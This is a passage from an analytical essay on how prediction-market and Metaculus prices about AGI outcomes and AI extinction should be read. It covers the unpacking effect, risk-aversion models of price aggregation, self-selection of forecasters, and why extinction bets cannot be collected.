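Similar answers have much higher percentages when grouped together. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tagged J, C and M as "alignment relatively easy", and they total 45% in the table. Another forum reader regrouped the 2023 prices and found that, excluding the residual answer, 74% of the probability was on answers that relied mostly on luck. She classified the answers by her own judgement, so the 74% is rough. But someone who sees only the separate small percentages could easily miss that traders mostly expected good futures to come about without heroic effort.

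### Fifteen stories, or six stages

Yudkowsky attached a warning to the market that people give an outcome more probability when it is split into many named parts and the alternative is left whole. He wrote that he could "rationalize at least 15 different stories" about how things might turn out okay. The answers have no room to explain why each story is unlikely, and the page has no matching list of ways things could go badly, so a reader can come away more hopeful than the evidence justifies.

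Psychologists call this the *unpacking effect*. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, one group of people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%. Those add up to 73%, although the three categories cover the same deaths.

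Tversky and Koehler's explanation, *support theory*, is that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. Writing *s* for support, the judged probability of A against B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)].

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then the theory says that

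s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts of an outcome reminds readers of evidence they didn't think of when they read the general description. Suppose a reader starts with a support of 1 for both "AGI goes okay" and "AGI goes badly", and so puts each at 50%. If a list of fifteen routes to an okay outcome raises the support for "okay" to 3 while "badly" stays at 1, the reader's probability of an okay outcome rises to 75%, even though the reader has only seen that outcome described in more detail.

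Betting doesn't necessarily correct the error. In 2013 Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported experiments in which they divided the same possible results into different sets of contracts. Prices were biased toward 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of contracts, so dividing a range of results into more contracts raised its total price. The experiments covered basketball, football and laboratory questions, and traders could expect to learn the results within weeks. If the bias persists even when traders get results that soon, a market that closes in 2200 probably has it too.

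One trader in Yudkowsky's market reasoned this way. In a comment on the page of 24 November 2025, the trader asked why so many plausible answers were below 0.5%, when one would expect nearly all of them to be within a factor of ten of about 6%. An equal split among the seventeen answers gives each 5.9%. But that starting point depends on how many answers Yudkowsky wrote. If he had merged J, C and M into one answer, the same reasoning would have given them a combined starting probability of about 7% instead of 18%.

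His warning concerns the total probability of okay outcomes, which this market doesn't measure. The market's answers always total 100%, so unpacking can only move probability from one answer to another, most likely away from the residual answer, "something wonderful" that isn't on the list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a similar effect in their 1970s research on fault trees. They gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start, and removed some of the causes from some people's lists. Those people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The residual answer's price may well be too low for the same reason. It was 22% in a forum reader's 2023 copy of the prices, and it has been lower in every later copy here.

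The joke answer gives a rough idea of how much of a small price is noise. It says that reality allocates more probability to okay outcomes because someone has divided them into many categories. Nobody can believe that this will be the reason for a good future, yet it stood at 3%, level with E. On 14 September 2025 it was again at 3%, while worldwide coordination was at 1.7%. (Prices near 1% have difficulties of their own, which come from the way people trade on Manifold.)

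Listing the requirements for an outcome can also make it seem less likely than it is. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from the 2016 US election. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from the early free-for-all to the endgame, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

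By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Giving him 50% at each of the two remaining stages would have meant 25%, which was too low because passing one stage is evidence about the next. A candidate who has survived scrutiny and won early primaries is probably stronger than forecasters thought, so his chance at the fifth stage should be well above the 50% that seemed generous at the start. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* adds that people find it hard to revise their views far enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. It also describes a second error, forgetting that there may be another way to reach a stage, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much in Silver's forecast.

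Defenders of the method are right that multiplying is valid if every stage is necessary and every probability accounts for the earlier successes. Suppose answer A needs four things to happen: governments agree, the agreement lasts, mind enhancement works, and the result meets the 20% standard. If each has a 50% chance, the probability of answer A is about 6%. If the first has a 50% chance but its success makes each of the other three 80% likely, the probability is about 26%. The two estimates differ only because of what a forecaster thinks the first success would reveal about the world.

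*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* connects the two errors. People tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable, which can lead them to underestimate each item in a long chain of requirements and get a product that is far too small. The same tendency can make them overestimate each item in a long list of alternatives, so the total is far too large. If fifteen separate routes to an okay outcome each have a true chance of 1%, the total chance is 15%. A reader who gives each route a modest-sounding 5% will get 75%.

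Pointing out either error doesn't settle whether AGI is dangerous, and each side can accuse the other of making one. A Manifold trader answered Yudkowsky's warning by writing that the good outcomes are "even more disjunctive than that". His claim depends on the extra routes being real and separate, which we can't determine by counting them.

### Is 20% of the best possible future "okay"?

Many traders and forum readers thought Yudkowsky had set the standard oddly high. One forum reader asked why 20% of the maximum should be okay when 0.00002% is not. This is a serious question because if the best future fills a great many galaxies with happy people, a millionth of what Yudkowsky asks for might still be better than anything people can now imagine. The reader had in mind an AI that "pensions off" humanity with a small share of the universe and keeps the rest. He doubted that anyone would get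 such a pension but thought it would feel great.

Others objected that the standard makes the alternatives sound worse than they are. One pointed out that the standard could count a perfected human civilization spanning hundreds of galaxies as a loss, and said that calling AI extraordinarily likely to end badly would be misleading if "badly" included such a future. Another compared the situation to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where staying alive is an okay result even if the ticket doesn't win.

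The best defense of a high threshold for a good outcome was based on scale. Two futures may look equally good to us because both exceed what people can picture, even if one has a million times less of everything good. But those who lived in the lesser future would have reason to mind the difference, and someone who values each additional happy life equally should care about it too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about ethics. A person who mainly wants her family to survive will set the threshold far lower than someone who wants to maximize total value in the universe.

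Yudkowsky replied that the figure is "arbitrary and personal". Given how bad things look to him, he would accept a result at roughly 20% or a bit more, but would keep looking for something better if it were much lower. Traders are therefore betting on one man's threshold for a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

The threshold also affects the individual prices. A future in which AGIs keep most of the universe and leave humans comfortable on Earth would satisfy many people, but it misses the threshold, so the market excludes it. That lowers the price of answers such as H, in which humanity is only one of several powers. One trader argued that L can't win either, because waiting for a new civilization would lose too much of the reachable universe, while another thought this depended on how well the next civilization used what was left. A third trader considered alignment the easier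 part, and expected that capturing a fifth of all attainable value would take luck that nobody can yet imagine. If he is right, the chance of an okay outcome is tiny even if alignment goes well, and the percentages in the table only show how that tiny chance is divided among the answers.

### One answer went from 1.5% to 33%

The market has existed long enough to compare prices over time. The columns below are in order of trader count, which is also the order in which the copies were saved, except for the misleading March copy.

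| Answer | 8 Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | 14 Sep 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 15 Dec 2025 | 23 Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 553 | 559 | 578 | 582 | 585 | 593 |
| J: simple training works | 23% | 17% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| C: easier than predicted | 8% | 15% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| M: AI does the research | 9% | 13% | 12% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| K: new kind of AI | 12% | 9% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
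| I: gradual progress | 5% | 8% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| D: AGIs seek human help | 8% | 1.2% | 5% | 11% | 1% | 1.3% |
| A: worldwide coordination | 5% | 7% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3% |
| E: lucky accident | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Something else | 8% | 8% | 12% | 9% | 8% | 16% |

E's price history is the clearest reason not to quote a single day's price. Traders gave E 1.5% on 24 November 2025. Three weeks later it was the favorite at 33%, though only three new traders had joined, and by February it was back at 1.3%. No news about AI could plausibly justify both the rise and the fall, but anyone who looked in December might have reported that a third of good futures depend on an unaligned AI having pleasant tastes.

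The other large changes look similar. D fell from 8% to 1.2%, rose to 11%, then fell to 1%. The price of I more than tripled between December and February. Coordination fell from 7% to 1.1% in a few months. J is the exception, staying between 16% and 23% throughout.

The comments explain some of this. One trader said he had bought E up from 1% to 8% because he thought a broad class of superintelligences might come to value happy experience. Another asked why the market had become so erratic in the past week and was told that its probabilities were "very easy to move". Earlier, someone noticed that betting Ṁ3 would raise one obscure answer from 0% to 10%.

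K once reached 80%, apparently because a user called Krantz has strong beliefs about it. He hopes to build a system of collective human intelligence, and admitted that he might lose on a technicality because his system "isn't actually AI". He said he was betting mainly to convey information to intelligent people who influence research. Another trader offered to bet up to Ṁ10,000 against K at 80%, which would have kept the price from rising further until buyers had used up the order. Bets like Krantz's are partly advertising, and they make the price a poor summary of what the several hundred other traders believe.

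Broad groups of answers are steadier than single ones. J, C and M together stood at 40%, 45%, 35%, 37%, 31% and 37% in the six copies, and the low of 31% came when E had taken a third of the market. Traders disagree a great deal about which easy solution will work, but the combined price of the easy solutions has moved much less than their individual prices.

### The duplicates disagree with the original

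In the early days, users couldn't bet directly against an answer unless they already owned shares in it. To lower J's price, they had to buy every other answer. This is equivalent in principle, since one share of each other answer pays out whenever J loses, but with seventeen answers it took so much work that an overpriced answer could stay overpriced.

Somebody therefore opened a second market with the same answers, in which traders could bet against any of them. On 20 September 2024, K led at 20%, followed by I at 12% and C at 10%, while J was at 5%. In December 2025, K was still at 20% and J had fallen to 4%, less than a quarter of its price in the original market.

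The duplicate had only 13 traders by December 2025, and its trading volume had grown from Ṁ2,539 to Ṁ2,634 in about fifteen months. Its prices are mostly the opinions of a few people who stopped paying attention. The original now also allows skeptics to bet against J, and its comments record several such bets. The duplicate's 4% price for J therefore doesn't show that J falls that low as soon as skeptics can bet against it. The difference in price does mean that the first figure a reader finds depends heavily on which of the two identically titled markets comes up in a search.

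A second duplicate lets users write the answers. It was an active market in July 2025, with 349 traders and Ṁ170,000 in volume. The leading answer, at 15%, was "we create a truth economy", with a link to one of Krantz's own markets. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second at 14%, and a long insult about Yudkowsky's reasoning was third at 12%. Together these three held 41% of the probability, which left less for more conventional answers, such as humanity coordinating to prevent potentially unsafe AI (6%) and an indefinite worldwide ban (1.9%).

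The most informative comparison is with a market where explanations don't compete. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* uses Bensinger's tags and resolves YES for every tag that is true of the world. On 9 May 2026, its highest prices were 52% for "brakes hit", 49% for "huge alignment effort", 48% for slow and gradual gains in AI, and 41% for "alignment relatively easy". The prices of all thirteen tags add up to about 410%, so if they are right, an okay world would have about four of the tags on average.

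Coordination looks far more promising here than in the original, where answer A has stood between 1.1% and 7% since June 2025. "Brakes hit" is at 52%. Both figures can be right, because the tag would be true if people slowed AI down in any meaningful way, even if the slowdown wasn't worldwide, didn't lead to mind enhancement, or mattered less than other things. A has to be the best explanation of the whole outcome. Adding B, which also involves delay, and O, which might, only brings the original's February total to 14%, so overlap and strict wording must account for a lot of the difference.

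The tag market had only 25 traders, though, and its prices aren't fully consistent. "Brakes hit" and "brakes not hit" look like opposites but total 80% rather than 100%. The two markets are closest on easy alignment, with 41% in the tag market and 37% for J, C and M combined in February. Some other answers might also qualify for the tag, so the match is only approximate.

Manifold users also opened a side market on whether Yudkowsky's original will resolve N/A, meaning that Manifold cancels it. The price was 29% in September 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, and the lack of change probably reflects a lack of trading more than settled opinion. Manifold might cancel the original because AGI went badly, because it never arrived, or because nobody could apply the 20% standard. Users can bet on the reason for an N/A in a separate market. If AGI killed everyone, the original would not be cancelled,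 because nobody would be left to do it. The 29% price therefore doesn't imply a 71% chance of an okay outcome.

### A low price for coordination is not a case against trying it

Answer A, worldwide coordination to prevent AGI for long enough, was at 3% in February 2026. This is the probability that, if the outcome is okay, it came about through such coordination. A politician might reasonably ask whether an international agreement to delay AGI would make a good outcome more likely. The 3% doesn't measure that, because it isn't the probability of a good outcome given an agreement.

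Suppose, with invented numbers, that worldwide coordination happens in only 2% of futures. Where it happens, AGI goes okay 80% of the time, and elsewhere 40% of the time. The chance of an okay outcome is then

(0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.40) = 40.8%,

and coordination accounts for 0.016 ÷ 0.408, or about 4%, of the okay futures. Even if Manifold credited coordination in every one of those futures, A should trade at only 4% although coordination doubles the chance of success. Its price is low because traders expect governments not to coordinate. A government that took the low price as a reason not to bother would be helping to make it accurate.

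A market conditional on coordination, such as "If the world agrees to delay AGI, will the outcome be okay?", would be closer to what the politician needs. But its price would still not measure the effect of an agreement, because futures in which governments agree may differ from other futures in ways that matter more than the agreement.

Imagine that AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, governments have time to negotiate and reach an agreement 40% of the time, and AGI goes okay 80% of the time whether they do or not. If it is fast, they reach one 5% of the time, and AGI goes okay 20% of the time whether they do or not. Coordination has no effect at all in this example. But most agreements occur in the slow futures, which were safer anyway, and so

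P(okay given an agreement) = (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.025 × 0.20) ÷ 0.225 = 73%,

P(okay given no agreement) = (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.475 × 0.20) ÷ 0.775 = 43%.

Perfectly informed traders would price the two conditional questions 30 points apart, and an agreement would still be useless.

The bias can also run in the other direction. One forum reader expected leaders to stop improving AGI only after tests had vividly shown them dozens of ways it would try to destroy humanity. If governments coordinate mainly when AI proves especially dangerous, okay outcomes might be rarer in futures with an agreement than in those without one, even if the agreement saved many lives. If governments decided by lottery whether to sign, traders could separate the effect of an agreement from the circumstances that produced it, but governments are unlikely to do this.

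## How traders' beliefs combine into one price

By June 2026, 814 people had traded in Dillard's Manifold market on AI wiping out humanity, and the price stood at 14%. The same price can come from traders who roughly agree or from two camps with very different beliefs, so possibly none of the 814 believed the probability was 14%. To infer the traders' average belief from the price, a reader has to know how much people bet when they disagree with the price.

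For now, we assume that bets resolve soon and winners always get paid. Neither is true of a bet on human extinction, but combining beliefs is difficult even without those complications.

### If everyone bets all they have

Economists were reading prediction-market prices as probabilities before anyone had shown why they could. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) worked out what can be inferred from a price in a simple case. His traders are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about expected profit and would value an even chance of $100 as much as a certain $50. Each has a fixed budget and a fixed belief, and none can move the price alone. Such a trader puts her whole budget on whichever side she thinks is underpriced, even if her belief differs only slightly from the price.

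Give each trader one dollar. Write *p* for the price of a YES share and *s* for the proportion of traders whose belief is above *p*. Each of those traders buys 1/*p* YES shares, and each of the others buys 1/(1 − *p*) NO shares. Every YES share needs a NO share on the other side, so the price settles where

s ÷ p = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p),

which simplifies to *s* = *p*. The price is the proportion of traders who think the event more likely than the price. At 14 cents, a dollar buys about seven YES shares but only a little more than one NO share, so 14% of the traders can balance the other 86%. If Dillard's traders behaved like this, about 114 of the 814 would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 14%, and the other 700 would put it below.

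The price is the same however far above or below it those beliefs are, so it leaves the average belief uncertain. The average is lowest if the traders above the price are barely above it and everyone else is at zero:

p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p².

It is highest if the traders above the price are certain of the event and everyone else is barely below the price:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p².

The average belief can be anywhere from about 2% to 26% at a price of 14%, and from about 20% to 70% at the doom market's 45%. Manski's example was a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in October 2002. That price was consistent with an average belief anywhere from 56% to 94%.

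Manski notes that this range is narrowest, in percentage points, when the price is near 0 or 1, and concludes that such prices are very informative about the average. For disasters, the ratio between the top and bottom of the range often matters more. The top is 2/*p* − 1 times the bottom, which is 3 times at a price of 50%, 13 times at 14% and 199 times at 1%. Under Manski's assumptions, a 1% price is compatible with an average belief anywhere between about 0.01% and 2%, a difference that would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

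### If traders hold something back

Few people would bet all their money over a one-point disagreement with a price. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski by modeling traders who choose how much to bet. In their main model, traders have *log utility*, meaning that the value they place on money rises with its logarithm. Each doubling of their wealth therefore adds the same value, and they avoid any bet that could lose them everything.

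Take a trader with wealth *y* who gives the event probability *q* and buys *x* YES shares at price *p*. She ends up with *y* + *x*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and *y* − *xp* if it does not. She chooses *x* to maximize

q ln(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xp).

She stops buying when the expected benefit of one more share equals its expected cost, both measured in utility:

q(1 − p) ÷ [y + x(1 − p)] = (1 − q)p ÷ (y − xp).

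Solving for *x* gives

x = y(q − p) ÷ [p(1 − p)].

Her purchase is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, and a negative *x* means she buys NO. If she has $100 and believes the probability is 20% when the price is 14%, she buys about 50 YES shares for $7. If her belief were 26%, she would buy twice as many. A risk-neutral trader would spend all $100 in both cases.

Purchases of YES and NO balance when every trader's *x* adds up to zero. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for everybody, it drops out, and the price has to satisfy

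sum of y(q − p) = 0, so p = (sum of yq) ÷ (sum of y).

The price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, the price is the unweighted average, which is what most readers assume it to be.

He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs*, proved that when traders share one attitude to risk, the price equals their average belief only under log utility. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral trader, 1 for log utility, and higher for more cautious people. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, showed that if beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, a coefficient between ½ and 1 puts the price closer to 50% than the average belief is. A coefficient above 1 puts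 it further from 50%, so the price of an unlikely event understates the probability that traders give it on average. Gjerstad cites typical estimates of the coefficient of 0.5 to 1.5.

The market price is usually close to traders' average belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs covered a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average, although risk-neutral traders produced larger errors. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest for prices near $0 and $1. It grew when they doubled the range of beliefs. They also warn that the gap may not be small for mid-range prices when beliefs fall into two separate clusters.

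Wolfers and Zitzewitz's evidence from real markets is mostly encouraging. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he would win. They looked for sets of beliefs that would fit both facts, and the average belief was between 54% and 59% under every attitude to risk and shape of distribution they tried. They also compared betting prices on American football games with the probabilities that about 1,320 contestants per game entered in an online competition. Prices were close to the average forecast but somewhat further from 50%, which would fit traders with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5. A comparison of stock-option prices with a consumer survey suggested a coefficient of 1 or 2. These coefficients are rough because, in both comparisons, the people who stated their beliefs were not necessarily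 those who set the price.

Laboratory experiments can avoid that problem by recording traders' beliefs. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin measured participants' caution, put more and less cautious people into separate markets, and gave each trader a private clue about which of two equally likely states was true. Caution made no significant difference to prices. This supports reading prices as average beliefs, but the experiment started from even odds, where theory predicts the smallest errors, so it provides little evidence about a price of 1% or 14%.

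### Nine skeptics and one believer

In markets on AI outcomes, prices are low and traders are divided. Suppose ten people bet on whether AI will cause a catastrophe next year. If nine put the chance at 2% and one puts it at 90%, their average belief is 10.8% and their median is 2%. The table shows the market price under different attitudes to risk, first when all ten have equal amounts of money and then when the one who says 90% has as much as the other nine combined.

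| How they bet | Equal money | Believer holds half the money |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 50% |
| Log utility (coefficient 1) | 10.8% | 46% |
| More cautious (coefficient 3) | 6.7% | 39% |
| More cautious still (coefficient 5) | 5.2% | 36% |
| *Median of the ten beliefs, for comparison* | 2% | 2% |

If the traders are risk-neutral and have a dollar each, the price is 10 cents because the believer then buys ten YES shares and the nine skeptics together spend $9 on ten NO shares at 90 cents. The prices for cautious traders come from Gjerstad's formula for how much they buy. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, the believer stakes only about a fifth of her money, whereas with log utility she stakes almost nine tenths. The more cautious believer stakes less because winning would multiply her stake many times over, and she would get little extra satisfaction from the last few multiples.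 Her side of the market therefore shrinks, and the price falls well below the average belief.

Giving the believer half the money at least quadruples the price in every row, although nobody has changed their mind. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a price that gives rich traders more influence may be more accurate than a simple average if people who forecast well grow richer over time. Something similar should happen on Manifold, where successful traders accumulate mana. But they accumulate it by betting on elections, sports and product launches, and nobody has yet won a bet on whether AI would end the world. Skill at forecasting those other topics may not carry over to that question.

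Log utility also implies stakes that few people would accept. At a price of 10.8%, each skeptic would put about 81% of her wealth on NO. Real traders have many questions to choose from and usually set aside a small amount for each. If they spend all of it on whichever side looks cheap, they behave like Manski's traders, and a person's influence on the price depends on the amount she sets aside for this question rather than on her total wealth.

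The 10% price in the risk-neutral row is close to the average belief only by coincidence. If the nine skeptics raised their estimates from 2% to 9%, the average would rise to 17.1%, but the price would stay at 10% because one trader in ten would still have an estimate above it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009) derived a more general version of this effect in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*. When risk-neutral traders have limited money and different initial beliefs, the price underreacts to new information, and it underreacts more when those beliefs are further apart. Traders' opinions could therefore change a lot after alarming news even if the price on AI doom hardly moves.

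Traders also learn from the price itself. In Mantovani and Filippin's experiment, participants' beliefs moved toward the prices they had seen rather than toward the truth, and they disagreed less after trading than before. Manski showed that such learning does not affect the price in his model, provided nobody's belief crosses it. With log utility, it can matter a great deal who does the learning. If all ten people in the example move halfway from their original belief to the price, the price stays at 10.8%. If only the skeptics do so and the believer refuses to budge, the price *p* has to satisfy

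10p = 9 × (0.02 + p) ÷ 2 + 0.90,

which gives 18%. The skeptics' open-mindedness makes them bet less against her, so her stubbornness earns her extra weight. If instead she moved halfway and they refused to, the price would be 6.6%.

### One percent or thirteen

Forecasters on Metaculus don't have budgets or place bets, but their forecasts about AI and human extinction have the same difficulty. By October 2024, 70 people had answered will_aldred's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The median was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%, and Metaculus displayed 1%.

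If the mean counts everyone equally, at least nine of the 70 people must have been above 1%, because even eight forecasts of 99.9% would not have raised it to 13.2%. Very different crowds could still produce both that mean and the displayed figure of 1%. Perhaps 61 people said 1% and nine said 96%, which would mean a small group is nearly sure that AGI will kill everyone. Or perhaps 36 people said 1% and the other 34, almost half the group, said 26%.

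If these people bet against one another with equal budgets and log utility, the price would be about 13% for either crowd. If they were risk-neutral instead, the price would be 13% for the first crowd and 26% for the second. A platform could therefore display 1%, 13% or 26% even if everyone agreed on what each person had forecast.

This difference in arithmetic is a good explanation for much of the gap between Manifold's 14% and Metaculus's 2% for AI catastrophe by 2100. Those figures differ by a factor of seven, while the median and mean of a single Metaculus crowd differed by a factor of 13. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 13.2% mean comes from a different question and date. Still, the way the platforms calculate their figures probably accounts for the gap that someone might read as Manifold users being seven times as worried as Metaculus users.

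Metaculus wants its community prediction to respond to big changes in opinion while being ["fairly insensitive to outliers"]. This is reasonable because some extreme forecasts are careless or mischievous. In the football competition that Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied, about 40% of players entered 0% or 100% for at least a tenth of their games, but those players made up only 5% of the top-scoring twentieth of the field. If the people who put extinction at 96% are like them, they should have as little influence as the median gives them.

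The blog post *Metaculus and medians* argues the other side. Its main example is a forecast of monkeypox infections in 2022, for which Metaculus displayed a median of about 248,000 while the mean of the combined forecast was about 1.7 million. Someone planning an epidemic response needs to allow for an unlikely but enormous outbreak, which raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median. The post also objects to "one user, one vote", because a forecaster with unusual knowledge counts no more than someone who is making things up. In a market, she could get more weight by staking more.

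On a yes/no question like extinction, a reader who has no idea which of the 70 forecasters to trust, and would be willing to adopt the belief of one chosen at random, should use the mean, 13.2%, as her own probability. She can reasonably go lower if she thinks high forecasts are more often mistaken than low ones. Using the median discounts the high forecasts almost entirely. To justify that, she needs an argument about AI as well as a general distrust of outliers, especially since AI specialists and forecasters with excellent records also disagree widely about extinction.

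Past accuracy offers little help in choosing between ways of combining forecasts. Metaculus used to calculate a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good records. According to Metaculus, its Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) on questions that resolved in 2021 was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction. On the Ragnarök questions, however, weighting by track record cut the implied chance of near extinction by more than two thirds, and no one can use resolved questions to check whether that was an improvement.

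### Who turns up

Manski points out that a prediction market provides information only about people who choose to trade, whereas a survey can draw a random sample. Metaculus has the same limitation, since anyone can sign up and nobody has to answer a particular question. Thousands of people forecast there, but only 168 had answered the extinction question about two years after it opened.

Those 168 are unlikely to be typical even of Metaculus users, who already have an unusual interest in AI and in doing good. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the site, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Yudkowsky started Manifold's market on okay outcomes, and his announcement reached forum readers who already followed arguments about AI risk. Many people on both sites will have read those arguments before betting or forecasting.

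Such crowds may exaggerate the danger, because people who worry about AI have more reason to seek out a question about extinction, and people who find the idea silly may never open the page. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 900 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 100 put it at 30%, for an average of 4.8%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second answer the question, there are nine participants from the first group and ten from the second, and their average is 16.7%.

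Differences in who takes part can just as easily lower the average. Skeptics may bet against doom because they expect an easy profit or enjoy proving alarmists wrong, while worried people may find the bet distasteful, or pointless because they could hardly collect if they won. If one in ten of the unworried takes part and only one in fifty of the worried does, there are 90 skeptics and two believers, and the average is 2.6%. Metaculus is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because its median forecast of extinction is among the lowest anywhere despite its close links to people who worry about AI.

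People who bet for pleasure need not distort a market's price, as long as enough others will take the opposite side. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of baseball fans backing the Red Sox. If fans push the price of a Red Sox win too high, profit-seekers can bet against the team until the price comes back down. In AI markets, people who bet YES as a warning and people who bet NO to mock them both resemble these fans, and they may distort the price unless other traders care enough to correct it.

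Play money can be enough of an incentive when results come quickly. In the 2003 football competition, Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked at two mock entries that copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money exchange. The entries finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. But football traders saw results every week and could learn from their mistakes, and they bet on games that attract committed supporters of both teams.

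Manski suggests asking people directly for their probabilities, and paying them under a proper scoring rule if they need an incentive to answer carefully. Surveying a random sample about AI extinction would remove the self-selection but include many people who had never thought about the question. It would also show how much their answers varied, which a price or a median doesn't show.

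## Bets that cannot be collected after a catastrophe

If AI wipes out humanity in 2060, people who hold YES shares in Dillard's market on Manifold will have been right, but no one will be alive to pay or collect their winnings. People who bet NO don't have this problem, because they win only if someone is still alive to pay them. A trader who accounts for this will pay less for a YES share than the probability she gives the event.

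### What a dollar is worth if the bet wins

How much less depends on λ (lambda), the value of an extra dollar to a trader if the event happens, divided by its value to her if it does not. For a bet on a football match, λ is about 1. If a dollar would do her only a tenth as much good after the event, λ is 0.1, and if she would be dead, it is zero.

Suppose she gives the event probability *q* and buys a YES share at price *p*. If the event happens, she gains 1 − *p* dollars, each worth λ to her. If it does not, she loses *p* dollars, each worth 1. Her expected gain is

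λq(1 − p) − (1 − q)p,

which is zero when

p = λq ÷ (λq + 1 − q).

With *q* at 30% and λ at 0.1, this is 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%. She will pay at most about 4 cents, even though she thinks the event has a 30% chance. The table shows the most that traders with other beliefs would pay.

| Belief | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
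| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 0% |

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the chance of an event divided by the chance that it does not happen:

p ÷ (1 − p) = λ × q ÷ (1 − q).

A λ of 0.1 divides the odds by ten. To recover a belief from a price, a reader has to divide the price's odds by λ, and the result is very sensitive to the value of λ. Dillard's 14% would correspond to a belief of 25% if λ were 0.5, 62% if it were 0.1, and 94% if it were 0.01.

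When λ is zero, even someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone should bet on survival. If she buys NO for 86 cents, she makes 14 cents if she is wrong, and if she is right she loses only money that she could never have used.

The analysis so far covers a single trader, and a divided crowd behaves a little differently. The nine skeptics at 2% and one believer at 90% produced a price of 10.8% when they bet with log utility and equal wealth. If λ is 0.1 for all ten, the price drops to 4.9%, which is the average of the formula's results for each trader. Applying the formula to the average belief of 10.8% would instead give 1.2%, which is far too low.

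Metaculus's points raise the same difficulty, since nobody can enjoy a good score after extinction. A forecaster who enters *r* and cares about points only as much as λ allows will maximize

λq ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r),

and the best *r* turns out to be the same λq ÷ (λq + 1 − q). With λ at zero she should enter 0.1%, the lowest forecast that Metaculus accepts. Many forecasters evidently don't do this, because the mean forecast for extinction within five years of AGI was 13.2% in October 2024. Metaculus encourages people to enter their true beliefs on such questions, and some of them plainly care more about doing so than about points. The median of 1% could still be somewhat too low if others play for the score.

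### When a good outcome looks too unlikely, and when too likely

Extinction is only the extreme case of an event that changes what money is worth. Advanced AI might instead make goods so cheap and plentiful that an extra dollar hardly matters. Suppose a market asks whether AI will bring such abundance, and the alternative is a world much like today's. If a dollar is worth a fifth as much in the abundant world, λ is 0.2, and a trader who gives abundance a 50% chance will pay

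0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 17 cents.

Traders expect to be so well off that they would have little use for the winnings, so an observer who read the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that they were pessimistic about AI.

If the alternative is extinction, the error goes the other way, and the price overstates the chance of the good outcome. A dollar is worth less in the abundant world than it is today, but it is worth nothing if nobody is alive to spend it. A trader who gives the good outcome only a 10% chance would then pay nearly a dollar for YES, because she would be dead in any future where she lost the bet.

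Most questions about good outcomes have several alternatives at once. Writing *v* for the value of a dollar in each possible future, the most a trader will pay is

p = q(good) × v(good) ÷ (sum of q × v over all futures).

Suppose two people both give a good outcome a 51% chance and think money would then be worth 0.2 times what it is now. The first gives extinction a 5% chance and puts the remaining 44% on futures in which money keeps its current value. She will pay 0.102 ÷ 0.542, or 19 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the outcome is good. The second gives extinction 45% and ordinary futures 4%, so he will pay 0.102 ÷ 0.142, or 72 cents. His bets make him look more optimistic than her, although he thinks extinction is nine times as likely as she does.

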